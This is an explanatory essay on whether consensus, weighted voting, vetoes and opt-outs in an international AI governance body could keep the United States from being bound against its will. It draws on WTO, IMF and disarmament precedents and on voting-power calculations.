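# Voting rules, vetoes and opt-outs in an international AI body: could they assure the United States that it will not be bound against its will?

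## What does it mean for an international body to bind the United States?

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty, with a council or assembly where members make decisions and usually a permanent staff. Several hundred exist, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the International Whaling Commission. An AI body would be one such organisation, with power to set, verify or enforce rules on advanced AI. As of December 2026, no international body can impose binding AI rules on the United States, and the US government opposes creating one.

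Many Americans who dislike the idea of an international AI body object that other countries could outvote the United States and impose rules on it, a concern much older than AI. Existing organisations use four devices that might answer this objection. Under a consensus rule, any member can stop a decision by objecting. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. A permanent-member veto lets a few named states stop a decision by voting against it, and an opt-out lets a state exempt itself from a decision while the others go ahead. How much protection these devices offer depends on what "bind" means, and people use the word for quite different things.

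### One consent, many decisions

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. In the United States, the president negotiates a treaty and can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present consent, though for some agreements Congress passes an ordinary law instead. With most treaties, the text the Senate approved largely settles the country's obligations. But when a treaty creates a decision-making body, the Senate approves a procedure that the members can use to make rules for decades. They may one day adopt a rule that no senator ever read and that the American delegate voted against, and the rule can still create a legal duty for the United States. The objection is that a state consents once, on joining, and that this consent covers later decisions it never approved.

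For a long time governments took much the same view. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note useful mainly for the scholarship it points to, summarises this history. Early organisations decided by unanimity because people believed that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. Technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because unanimity was impractical for them and their powers were narrow enough that governments could accept losing a vote. Majority voting spread more widely after the First World War. An American who objects to it today is defending the older rule. The history suggests that states relax that rule when the remit is narrow and the stakes are low, but advanced AI meets neither condition.

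### Decisions, recommendations, findings and pressure

A binding decision creates a legal duty for a member state under international law. The standard example is a UN Security Council resolution on security, which can bind every UN member, including the great majority that are not on the Council. Strictly stated, the objection is only about binding decisions.

A recommendation creates no such duty, however lopsided the vote. The UN General Assembly gives each member one vote, and its resolutions are not binding except on matters such as the UN's own budget. According to Forethought, the powerful states foresaw that the majority would outvote them there and made sure that the resolutions would have no legal force. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of a scientific panel on AI. The United States cast one of the two votes against, and it has no duty to follow anything the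 panel writes.

It is harder to say whether a state is bound against its will when a court, trade panel or inspectorate finds that it has broken a rule it had already accepted. In principle the finding creates no new rule, but a judge can stretch an old one, which is a long-standing American complaint about trade rulings. Voting safeguards often offer no protection against such findings. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), Forethought notes, members adopt final rulings automatically unless there is a consensus against them. Under this "reverse consensus" rule, a ruling can be blocked only if the winning side also agrees to reject it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a weaker arrangement. Its board can refer a state to the Security Council but cannot itself punish the state. An AI body with inspectors would probably issue findings much more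 often than it changed its rules, so findings may matter more than the attention they get suggests.

An international body can also put pressure on a state without legal force. The G20, a forum of large economies, cannot compel anybody, yet national governments cite the language it agrees on when they act at home, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies operating in Europe and puts no duty on the United States, but an American company that wants European customers has to comply with rules on which no American official voted. The United States has used this kind of pressure too. In the 1990s, when some members of the old trade agreement, the GATT, balked at new commitments, the United States and the other major trading powers withdrew from it and signed a new treaty creating the WTO. Anyone who wanted to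 keep trading with them on the old terms had to follow. Every member formally consented, so no voting rule protects a state against this kind of pressure.

Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish pooling, where member states give up their individual vetoes and decide by some form of majority, from delegation, where they hand authority to an independent body such as a secretariat. An organisation may delegate without pooling, keeping every national veto but still having a powerful staff. If an AI body's technical staff could decide by themselves which training runs count as dangerous, the United States could hold a full veto in the council and seldom get to use it.

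### In international law and in American courts

Suppose the body does adopt a binding decision over American opposition. What happens in Texas or Virginia? Quite possibly nothing, at first.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican nationals by failing to tell them promptly that they could contact their consulate. It ordered the United States to have its courts review the convictions. In the leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this judgment created an obligation under international law but held that American courts could not enforce it as domestic law unless Congress acted. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which was lawful under American law but put the United States in breach of international law.

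A 2006 ruling on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is closer to the AI problem. The treaty's members meet regularly and take further decisions, including how much methyl bromide (a pesticide) each country may still use. An environmental group argued that these decisions bound the US Environmental Protection Agency, but a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It held that decisions taken after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce, and it warned that the opposite reading would raise a constitutional problem because it would let an international body make American law. Congress can also pass a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, and American courts will then apply the statute.

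A compute limit adopted abroad would not by itself close an American data centre. Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, would have to act. Contrary to what some critics imagine, foreign officials could not give orders directly to American companies, at least unless Congress passed a statute telling an agency to apply the body's decisions automatically. Opponents would surely challenge such a statute in court.

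This offers limited reassurance, because the international duty remains whatever an American court decides. Other states can point to the breach, and in some systems, including the WTO's, they can win permission to retaliate. A government that intends to ignore any decision it dislikes also gives its partners little reason to keep their own commitments. American courts protect against enforcement at home, while the four devices address whether the duty arises at all.

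### Four devices and one invented decision

Imagine an AI body whose members have agreed to forbid any single training run above 10^28 operations. Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is a rough measure of how powerful the model will be. A group of members now proposes to lower the ceiling to 10^27. Washington is against it. (All the figures are invented.)

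Under a consensus rule, the body adopts the proposal if no member present formally objects. If the American delegate objects, the proposal fails and the ceiling stays at 10^28, but the delegate must be present to object. A unanimity rule requires every member entitled to vote to vote yes, so a single member's absence is enough to stop a decision.

Suppose an international AI body weights votes by financial contribution and requires 85 percent of the votes to make a change. If the United States pays a fifth of the budget, it has 20 percent of the votes and can block any change, much as it can block the largest decisions at the IMF. But if other members start to pay more and the American share falls to 14 percent, the United States can no longer block changes alone, even though the voting rule has not changed.

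With a permanent-member veto, the treaty names the states that can each block a decision. The United States would be one of them and could keep the ceiling unchanged by voting no, whatever its share of the budget. The other named states, presumably including China, would have the same right.

With an opt-out, the body can adopt the lower ceiling of 10^27, but Washington can reject it before the deadline. The ceiling then takes effect for everyone except the United States and any other state that rejected it. Many opt-outs use tacit acceptance, which treats a member that has not objected by the deadline as having agreed, so a distracted administration could take on an obligation by failing to respond in time. Even if the United States opted out, the ceiling would apply to American companies' data centres in countries that accepted it.

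If the United States instead proposed the lower ceiling, having decided that training runs above 10^27 are dangerous, every one of these devices would work against it. Under consensus, any member could refuse. China could use its veto. With 20 percent of the votes, the United States would still need another 65 percent, and under an opt-out, the country it is most worried about could exempt itself. The devices let the United States block decisions but don't help it obtain them. Whether this arrangement serves the United States depends on whether it expects to oppose rules more often than it wants them in the coming years, which is not obvious for the country with the strongest AI companies.

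Blocking also protects a state only if it can accept the default outcome, meaning whatever remains in force when the body fails to decide. In the example the default is the existing ceiling, so a deadlock suits Washington. Suppose instead that the treaty forbade all large training runs unless the body licensed each one. Under the same voting rule, a deadlock would then prevent American laboratories from carrying out these runs, and any other member could use its right to block against the United States. It therefore makes sense to identify the default first when assessing whether a proposed treaty protects American freedom of action.

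### Two costs that pull against each other

The standard argument against giving every state a veto comes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1999), in *The Calculus of Consent*, first published in 1962. In a group of *N* members where a proposal needs *k* votes to pass, each member faces two costs. The first, *E(k)*, is the loss it can expect from decisions that others adopt against its will. Buchanan and Tullock call this an external cost, and writers on international organisations call it exploitation cost. It falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity (*k = N*), because any member can then block a proposal. The second, decision cost or *D(k)*, is the time and concessions needed to gather *k* votes. It rises with *k*, and steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout knows that the others need its vote and can demand concessions in return.

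The best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E(k) + D(k)*. If bargaining cost nothing, that would always be unanimity. Because bargaining does cost something, the minimum usually lies lower, where requiring one more vote would add as much in decision cost as it saves in exploitation cost. But if a single bad decision would be ruinous, the sum may still be falling when *k* reaches *N*, and unanimity is then the best rule even if bargaining is slow and expensive. An American sceptic who thinks a hostile majority could cripple the country's most important industry is in effect claiming that AI is such a case. A small country that has no AI industry and fears accidents could accept the same theory but would put its own minimum much lower.

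Decisions become harder to reach as more states gain the power to block them. Suppose each of 100 members independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal. Under unanimity, the proposal has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing (0.95 to the power of 100). With 20 members, the chance is 36 percent. If five of the 100 states hold vetoes and the rest decide by majority, it is about 77 percent, and if only one holds a veto, about 95 percent. These figures are not forecasts, since real governments bargain and copy each other, but they illustrate why a great power might prefer its own veto to unanimity. Either rule protects it from being outvoted, but a single veto blocks far fewer proposals. The other 99 members can still be outvoted, and they also need the veto holder's agreement to pass anything.

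The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to relations between states. In Forethought's summary, they predict that groups of similar states will accept rules that require fewer votes, because members who want the same things have less to fear from each other. By that logic, members of a body that included both the United States and China would want a much stricter rule. Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. In their view, the root cause is the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, rather than the great powers or the weakness of international law. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on the issues it cares about most, at a price that rises with the square of the number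 bought, but concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

### What existing organisations chose

The political scientists Blake and Payton published the broadest count of these choices in 2015, covering 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought rounds their result to 45 percent majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, drops a few organisations from Blake and Payton's data, adds seven later ones, and also records whether each founding treaty lets members withdraw.

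| Voting rule at founding | Organisations | Share of total | With a withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 36% | 39 (41%) |
| Majority, one state one vote | 122 | 46% | 70 (57%) |
| Weighted | 48 | 18% | 37 (77%) |
| All | 264 | 100% | 146 (55%) |

In nearly two thirds of these organisations, a single member has no guaranteed way to stop a decision, which at first sight supports the American worry. But the count covers only voting rules, not what members vote on, so it groups majorities that can only recommend with majorities that can bind. Its three categories also don't include consensus. The WTO appears under majority voting, although its members normally decide by consensus and vote only if that fails. The count also gives a regional physics centre the same weight as the World Health Organization.

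According to Forethought's summary, Blake and Payton also found that small organisations and those concerned with security tend towards unanimity. An AI body's subject resembles security, which suggests unanimity. But if the body aimed at worldwide membership, its size would suggest majority voting, and its dependence on the few states with the chips and laboratories would suggest weighted votes.

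The withdrawal column bears on the complaint that a state consents only once, because a member with a right to leave renews its consent, in a sense, every year it stays. Daßler and colleagues argue that states likely to lose votes demand an exit as insurance. The pattern fits their argument, since the odds of finding a withdrawal clause are about 2.4 times as high where decisions do not need unanimity, and about four times as high once they control for subject and membership. They don't claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both together. They also stress that by a "weak" state they mean one that is weak inside the institution. A rich and powerful country can be weak in this sense if its preferences differ from everyone else's, and that is a fair description of the United States on AI regulation in 2026.

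Their model also shows the limits of exit. Suppose membership is worth *θ* to the minority, and the majority can adopt programmes that transfer *x* from the minority to itself. A minority with a veto can hold *x* at zero and keep all of *θ*, but if it can only leave, the majority can raise *x* until the minority is indifferent between staying and going. The right to leave stops membership from becoming a net loss, but it may preserve little of the gain.

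### The American position in 2026

The present US government's statements suggest that its objection is only partly about being outvoted. On 1 September 2026, before a G20 meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to set up any new institutions for governing AI. Stan notes that Washington wanted no bodies that could write rules at all, rather than rules it liked better. The G20 itself is a forum that cannot bind anyone.

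Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. He also dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates, comparing them to warnings about climate change, as RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) reported. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he allowed that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He has repeatedly justified his opposition by saying that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*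 (2026).

A veto would address part of this by letting Washington block any rule that slowed American companies down. It would not address the objection that the risks are exaggerated, or the worry that the body's mere existence would lend weight to regulation elsewhere. The request to the G20 seems to reflect the second concern.

Others want international oversight of AI. On the day of Trump's UN speech, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That may make American critics more suspicious of the idea.

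Control of Congress changes in January 2027. The new majority can hold hearings and write domestic AI law, but it cannot negotiate with other countries. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the Senate votes on a treaty only if the president sends it one.

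## Does a consensus rule protect the United States?

In a body that works by consensus, the chair would ask whether any member objects to the hypothetical proposal to lower the compute ceiling, and would declare it adopted if nobody spoke. An American delegate could stop it by objecting. At the WTO, for example, a delegate who objects doesn't have to give a reason. Consensus therefore fully answers the narrow concern that other countries could outvote the United States and impose a new rule on it, as long as an American delegate is present and willing to object.

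To block a decision under a consensus rule, the United States would have to attend the meeting. An administration that boycotted an AI body would stay protected under unanimity, where an absence stops a decision, but not under consensus. The League of Nations fell somewhere between the two, since its Council generally needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. A delegate who attends must also object in the right way. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the part of the WTO treaty that covers trade disputes, requires a formal objection, so a delegate who only reads a long complaint into the minutes does not block the decision.

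Some organisations also use a silence procedure, in which members receive a text and are taken to consent unless they object by a deadline. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, points out that an overstretched delegation can therefore consent to a text simply because it failed to keep up with the documents. The United States has plenty of diplomats, but it could also miss a deadline if the relevant post were vacant.

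Every other member has the same power to block proposals. China can stop an American proposal by objecting, and so can a country with no data centres.

### Why agreement gets harder as members join

If each member again has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is about 90 percent with 2 members, 60 percent with 10 and 21 percent with 30. With 166 members, as in the WTO, the chance is 0.02 percent, or one in five thousand.

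No real organisation behaves like this, partly because governments don't decide independently. Many follow an ally or a regional group. If 30 members decide as six blocs, only six independent decisions remain, and the chance of consensus rises from 21 to 74 percent. Rivalry lowers the chance. One draft AI agreement requires consensus only between the United States and China. If each government tended to distrust whatever the other liked, the chance would be far below the 90 percent calculated for two independent members.

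Bargaining also changes the figures. A competent chair rarely submits a text for decision while any member still intends to object. If the chair can win over four out of five objectors by softening the text or offering them something on another issue, each member's chance of accepting rises from 95 to 99 percent. But once members learn that objecting earns concessions, some will object to texts they could live with, and the chance of acceptance might fall to 90 percent.

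| Members | Each accepts with 90% chance | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 166 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 19% |

Small changes in members' willingness to agree matter a great deal in a large body but very little in a small one. The table also leaves out the concessions the chair made to reach 99 percent. A ceiling adopted by consensus may exempt half the members, so a high rate of adopted texts doesn't show that the body is achieving much.

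### The vote nobody calls at the WTO

The WTO is the obvious organisation to study here because it combines a consensus rule with binding obligations. Article IX of its founding agreement continues the GATT's practice of consensus, but provides that if members can't reach consensus, they decide by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote each. Members almost never vote. Legally, though, the others could outvote the United States on many matters today, and mainly custom prevents them from doing so.

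In 2026 Australia argued that voting is already the lawful fallback when consensus fails, so the veto rests only on practice. According to Naidu, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states replied that three quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule. Americans who value the veto are therefore relying on some of the organisation's poorest members to defend it. Like those Americans, these members want to keep the veto because they expect to lose votes.

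Other provisions limit what a majority could do. Changing the consensus rule requires every member's acceptance, so the United States can keep it in the treaty indefinitely. Most amendments that alter members' rights take effect once two thirds accept them, and then only for the members that accept. But three quarters of the members can decide that a state refusing an amendment must either leave or obtain the conference's permission to stay. Three quarters can also adopt an official interpretation of the existing rules, though they may not use one to bypass the amendment procedure. An American negotiator who won a consensus clause in an AI treaty would also need to check what the treaty allows when consensus fails.

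The United States has found the consensus rule confining. In the reform papers Naidu reviews, it proposes that groups of members make agreements outside the WTO and bring them in once a critical mass has joined, which now requires consensus under the treaty. It also wants an official interpretation under which each state judges for itself whether its security justifies a trade restriction. Adopting that interpretation would take a three-quarters vote, so it could pass even if as many as forty-one members opposed it. The European Union and Switzerland would keep the formal veto but discourage members from using it on decisions that don't affect their interests. None of these proposals is close to adoption. In late October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as having many ideas but little prospect of agreement.

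### When somebody else objects

In 1998 the WTO's members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, and they renewed the promise every few years. American technology companies benefited from it, and the United States went to the WTO's conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 hoping to make it permanent. The conference failed and the promise lapsed. USTR, the office that runs American trade policy, said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to extend the promise until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension.

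Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, however, reports that many countries blamed the United States for insisting first on a permanent promise and then on one lasting ten years or more. Brazil had also moved, from a two-year extension to a four-year one with a review halfway through, according to The Daily Star's *WTO conference concludes without major agreements*. Both accounts fit a bargaining failure in which each side waited for the other to give way until time ran out. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a General Council meeting in October also ended without restoring the promise.

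The promise would expire unless every member agreed to renew it, so any one of them could end it by refusing. If the rules of an AI agreement expired in the same way, any member could end a rule that the United States wanted to keep. Permanent rules would have the opposite problem, because any member could block their repeal.

A consensus rule lets a member block a body's decisions, but it doesn't prevent other members from making an agreement outside the body. The United States took this route itself after Yaoundé, when it announced that it had commitments from dozens of countries not to tax American digital transmissions and invited others into a separate agreement. If Washington blocked a compute ceiling, forty other countries could still adopt one among themselves.

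A powerful country can also bargain with more than its right to object. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus in trade talks. In law-based bargaining, governments respect the formal equality of members, and the results leave everyone somewhat better off, roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, strong states use leverage from outside the rules, above all access to their markets, which he calls "invisibly weighting" the process. Weak states may then consent to something that leaves them worse off than before, because refusing would leave them even worse off. Steinberg finds that members launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining, with the United States and Europe dominating the agenda. The clearest example is the American and European withdrawal from the old GATT to force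 through the new WTO treaty.

If he is right, formal equality limits the United States less than it appears to, because the United States can block what it dislikes and often push through what it wants. But his cases end with the founding of the WTO, when the Americans and Europeans were acting together and China was not yet a member. At Yaoundé the United States didn't get the extension it wanted, despite its huge market and, by its own count, the support of nearly every other member. American control over advanced chips and models might provide similar leverage in an AI body, but it would work much better on countries that need American technology than on China, whose consent would matter most.

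### Reverse consensus and the empty court

Under the old GATT, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus that included the loser. This angered the United States in the 1980s, when it wanted to enforce trade rules against others and threatened its own sanctions when it couldn't. The WTO treaty replaced this rule with reverse consensus, so members can reject a ruling only if all of them, including the winner, agree. The same rule applies to setting up the panel of judges that hears a case and to permitting retaliation against a state that doesn't comply.

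A member's objection can now delay a WTO dispute panel only once. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, including one of 25 percent on most Brazilian products, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, Brazil included, agrees to stop it.

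However, the drafters left ordinary consensus in place for appointments to the Appellate Body, so a single WTO member's objection keeps a seat empty. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, should have seven judges serving four-year terms and needs three to hear a case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some judges but let others fill their seats. The first Trump administration then blocked every replacement as terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had enough judges to hear a case. The last judge's term ended in November 2020, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments.

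The treaty doesn't allow members to adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges stays pending indefinitely. A losing government can therefore avoid a final ruling by appealing "into the void". The United States could do this if a panel finds against its tariffs on Brazil. In effect it has regained the power to block rulings that it gave up in the 1990s, and so has every other member, including those it might want to bring a case against. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025) counted 31 such appeals as of December 2024. By then 54 members, including the 27 EU countries but not the United States, had agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

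The United States says the judges broke the bargain first, by creating rights and obligations to which members had never agreed. In October 2026 it cited 56 examples from the Appellate Body's rulings between 2000 and 2019. This is the complaint about courts stretching old rules, and requiring consensus for new rules did not prevent it. Many other members reject the American reading of those rulings. At the November meeting Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented the 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused, as it had every time before.

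Those 132 members are almost 80 percent of the total, easily enough to win a vote, but they have not held one. Legal scholars disagree about whether they may. According to Pan, some scholars, including Henry Gao and Jennifer Hillman, argue that the WTO's General Council can appoint judges under its general power to vote. Geraldo Vidigal answers that the special consensus rule for disputes prevails, and that its purpose may well be to keep out any judge whom a member finds unacceptable. Pan favours a vote, but would appoint fewer than seven judges to show that it is an emergency measure. Members also worry about weakening consensus elsewhere and losing leverage for reform, and they have reason to fear the reaction of the United States, the largest single contributor to the WTO's budget.

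Support for filling the vacancies grew from 23 members in November 2017 to 130 by September 2023, according to Pan. That majority has a respectable legal argument for voting and still hasn't voted, which is good evidence that consensus protects a powerful member. It doesn't show whether a smaller country could have held out for so long.

The episode also suggests that a state which has lost its veto in one place will look for another, although the United States might have left the appointments alone if it had been content with the rulings. The same could happen in an AI body. Suppose its inspectors' findings took effect by reverse consensus, but appointing inspectors required ordinary consensus. A government that expected bad findings could block appointments and leave the inspectorate unstaffed. Drafters could close this gap by keeping each inspector in office until members agreed on a successor.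 They would still have to consider whether a state could block the budget instead, and whether a state with no veto left would withdraw.

### Three decades without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, is closer to AI in its subject. It has 65 members, including all the nuclear-armed states, and it needs consensus for everything, even its programme of work for the year. The rule didn't always paralyse the Conference, which completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and negotiated most of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 India blocked the test ban text, and the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India didn't sign, so the treaty doesn't bind it.

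The Conference has not produced a treaty since. Its main unfinished task is a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, for which members agreed a negotiating mandate in 1995. For years China tied those talks to negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2009 the members adopted a programme of work that covered the ban, but Pakistan has blocked the steps needed to carry it out ever since, because a halt in production would leave India with the larger stockpile. The consensus rule allowed the United States to avoid talks on space weapons, but it also allowed other countries to block a ban that several American presidents wanted.

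The consensus rule was only partly to blame for this deadlock. A majority vote could have started the negotiations, but it couldn't have made Pakistan stop producing plutonium, and India might have stayed out of a ban that didn't include Pakistan. Under another rule, the same conflict of interest would have surfaced later, when states decided whether to sign. But the consensus rule did stop members from even beginning to talk. An AI body could avoid that problem by requiring consensus for binding decisions and letting a majority set the agenda, open a study or start a negotiation.

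People who work in international organisations seem to think that deciding by consensus hinders the work. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed them for *Who performs better?*, and according to Forethought's summary, they gave organisations that decide by consensus lower ratings for solving problems. Regional organisations and those with independent secretariats received higher ratings. These ratings are insiders' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a measure of whether the problems shrank. Insiders also see every blocked proposal, but may count a majority decision as a success even when the losing states quietly ignore it. Founders also don't choose voting rules at random, and if they choose consensus for the subjects on which governments disagree most, those organisations would score badly under any rule.

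## When does weighted voting amount to a veto?

A consensus rule lets every member block a decision. Weighted voting can limit that power to one or two large members, who can then outvote the rest on many things and still protect themselves. Whether the United States would be one of them depends on its share of the votes and the share a decision needs.

Suppose a decision needs a share *q* of all the votes, and one member holds a share *w*. If that member refuses, the others can gather at most 1 − *w*. They fail if that is less than *q*, so a member can block alone when

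*w* > 1 − *q*

A member can block a decision alone if it holds more than 15 percent of the votes where decisions need 85 percent, more than one third where they need two thirds, or at least half where they need a simple majority. A member with exactly 15 percent can't block an 85 percent decision, because the other members have enough votes to pass it.

The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes at the IMF, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). The other 190 members together have 83.51 percent, so they can't take a decision that requires 85 percent without it. No other country can block such a decision alone, since Japan comes second with 6.14 percent and China third with 6.08. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium could block one together, with 15.42 percent, while China, India, Russia and Brazil fall just short with 13.52.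 The American veto isn't written into the IMF's treaty, but exists because the American share is 1.49 percentage points above 15 percent.

It also matters whether the threshold is a share of all members' votes or only of the votes cast. The IMF measures its 85 percent against all members' votes, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. An American boycott would block an amendment to the IMF's treaty, but it would not block one under a consensus rule. Ordinary IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so an absent member's votes are not counted.

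### Who gets how many votes at the IMF

Each IMF member has a quota, which is roughly its shareholding. The quota sets how much money the member must provide, how much it can normally borrow, and most of its votes. The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value follows five major currencies. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

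The American quota of SDR 82,994.2 million gives the United States 829,942 votes, and basic votes add 1,452. Ethiopia gets 3,007 votes from its quota and the same 1,452 basic votes. Basic votes thus make up a third of Ethiopia's total but less than 0.2 percent of the American total. Because of them, the United States has 17.42 percent of the quotas but only 16.49 percent of the votes.

Basic votes make up about 5.5 percent of the total. Many developing countries want to restore their original share of about 11 percent. That would leave the United States with roughly 15.5 percent, still just enough to block. If basic votes rose above about 14 percent of the total, the United States would lose its veto even if its quota did not change.

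Members negotiate their quotas, guided by a formula that gives a weight of 50 percent to the size of a country's economy, 30 percent to its openness, 15 percent to the variability of its trade and capital flows, and 5 percent to its reserves (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The negotiated quotas can stay far from the formula's results for decades.

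The IMF can make loans and most policy decisions by simple majority, but major decisions need a majority of 70 or 85 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022). The majorities required for the main decisions are as follows.

| Votes needed | Main decisions | Can the United States block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Loans and their conditions, most policies, choice of managing director, admission of new members | No |
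| 70% of all votes | Interest charged on ordinary loans, interest rate on SDRs, suspension of a member's voting rights | No |
| 85% of all votes | Changes in quotas, creation of new SDRs, gold sales, size of the Executive Board | Yes |
| 85% of all votes and three fifths of members | Most amendments to the treaty | Yes |

The other members can therefore outvote the United States on the IMF's daily business of lending money, some of it American, to governments that Washington may dislike. To block a loan, the United States needs allies with about another 33.5 percent of the votes. To block a decision that requires 70 percent of the votes, the support of Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom would be enough. The World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation, works similarly. In December 2019 it went ahead with a plan to lend China at least a billion dollars a year despite the US Treasury's objections.

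The IMF's 25-member Executive Board, which runs the Fund's daily business, rarely holds formal votes. The chair usually judges which way the directors lean, taking into account how many votes each one carries, so the weights still shape the result. But outsiders seldom see a count with the United States on the losing side.

Negotiators for an AI body would have to decide what majority each kind of decision requires. A change in the compute ceiling resembles a change in quotas, and the United States could plausibly insist on 85 percent. A licence for a single training run looks more like a loan. There might be dozens a year, and a body that needed 85 percent for each would struggle to keep up. If licences went by simple majority, a country that could block every change in the rules might still be outvoted on the decisions that matter most to its companies.

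### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often its vote changes the result. Political scientists measure this with the Banzhaf index, which is based on every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a proposal. A member is "critical" to a combination if the proposal would fail without that member's vote. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

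In an invented body, A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 15. Four members can form 16 combinations, counting the one in which nobody votes yes. Under a simple majority (51 votes), eight of them win: A with any one other member, A with any two, B, C and D together, and all four. A is critical in six of these and B, C and D in two each, for a total of 12, so A's index is 6/12.

At a threshold of 85, the only winning combinations are A, B and C together, and all four. A, B and C are critical in both, but D is never critical because the other three have exactly 85 votes without it.

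| Member | Votes | Banzhaf index at 51 votes | Banzhaf index at 85 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% | 33% |
| B | 25 | 17% | 33% |
| C | 20 | 17% | 33% |
| D | 15 | 17% | 0% |

D pays for 15 percent of the votes but, at the higher threshold, can never change the outcome. Petróczy notes that Luxembourg's vote in the Council of the European Community likewise could not change any outcome from 1958 to 1972.

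Raising the threshold from 51 to 85 votes gives A a veto, yet A's index falls from 50 to 33 percent because the index mixes two abilities, which the sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971. The first is the ability to block a decision. At 51 votes, A can defeat six of the eight winning combinations by leaving them, and at 85 it can defeat both of the two, so its power to prevent action rises from 75 to 100 percent. The second is the ability to get a decision passed. At 51 votes, A can make six of the eight losing combinations win by joining them, but at 85 it can do this for only two of 14. The first ability is the relevant one for an American who mainly fears being outvoted, and the second is relevant for one who wants the body to restrain China.

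Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, its highest body, at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.26 percent of the voting power, well above its 16.49 percent of the votes. At 85 percent, its power drops to 2.90 percent, the same to two decimal places as that of Japan, China and Germany. The United States can still veto proposals at that threshold, but the index assumes that countries vote at random, in which case a proposal almost never gets close to 85 percent and one more refusal rarely changes the outcome.

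Power and votes match most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.93 percent of the power. Petróczy argues that reformers should negotiate over the threshold as well as the weights, since thresholds are easier to change. That seems optimistic for the IMF's largest decisions. A 58 percent threshold would raise the share of votes needed to block a decision to 42 percent. This would end the American veto, and the United States could block the treaty amendment that the change requires.

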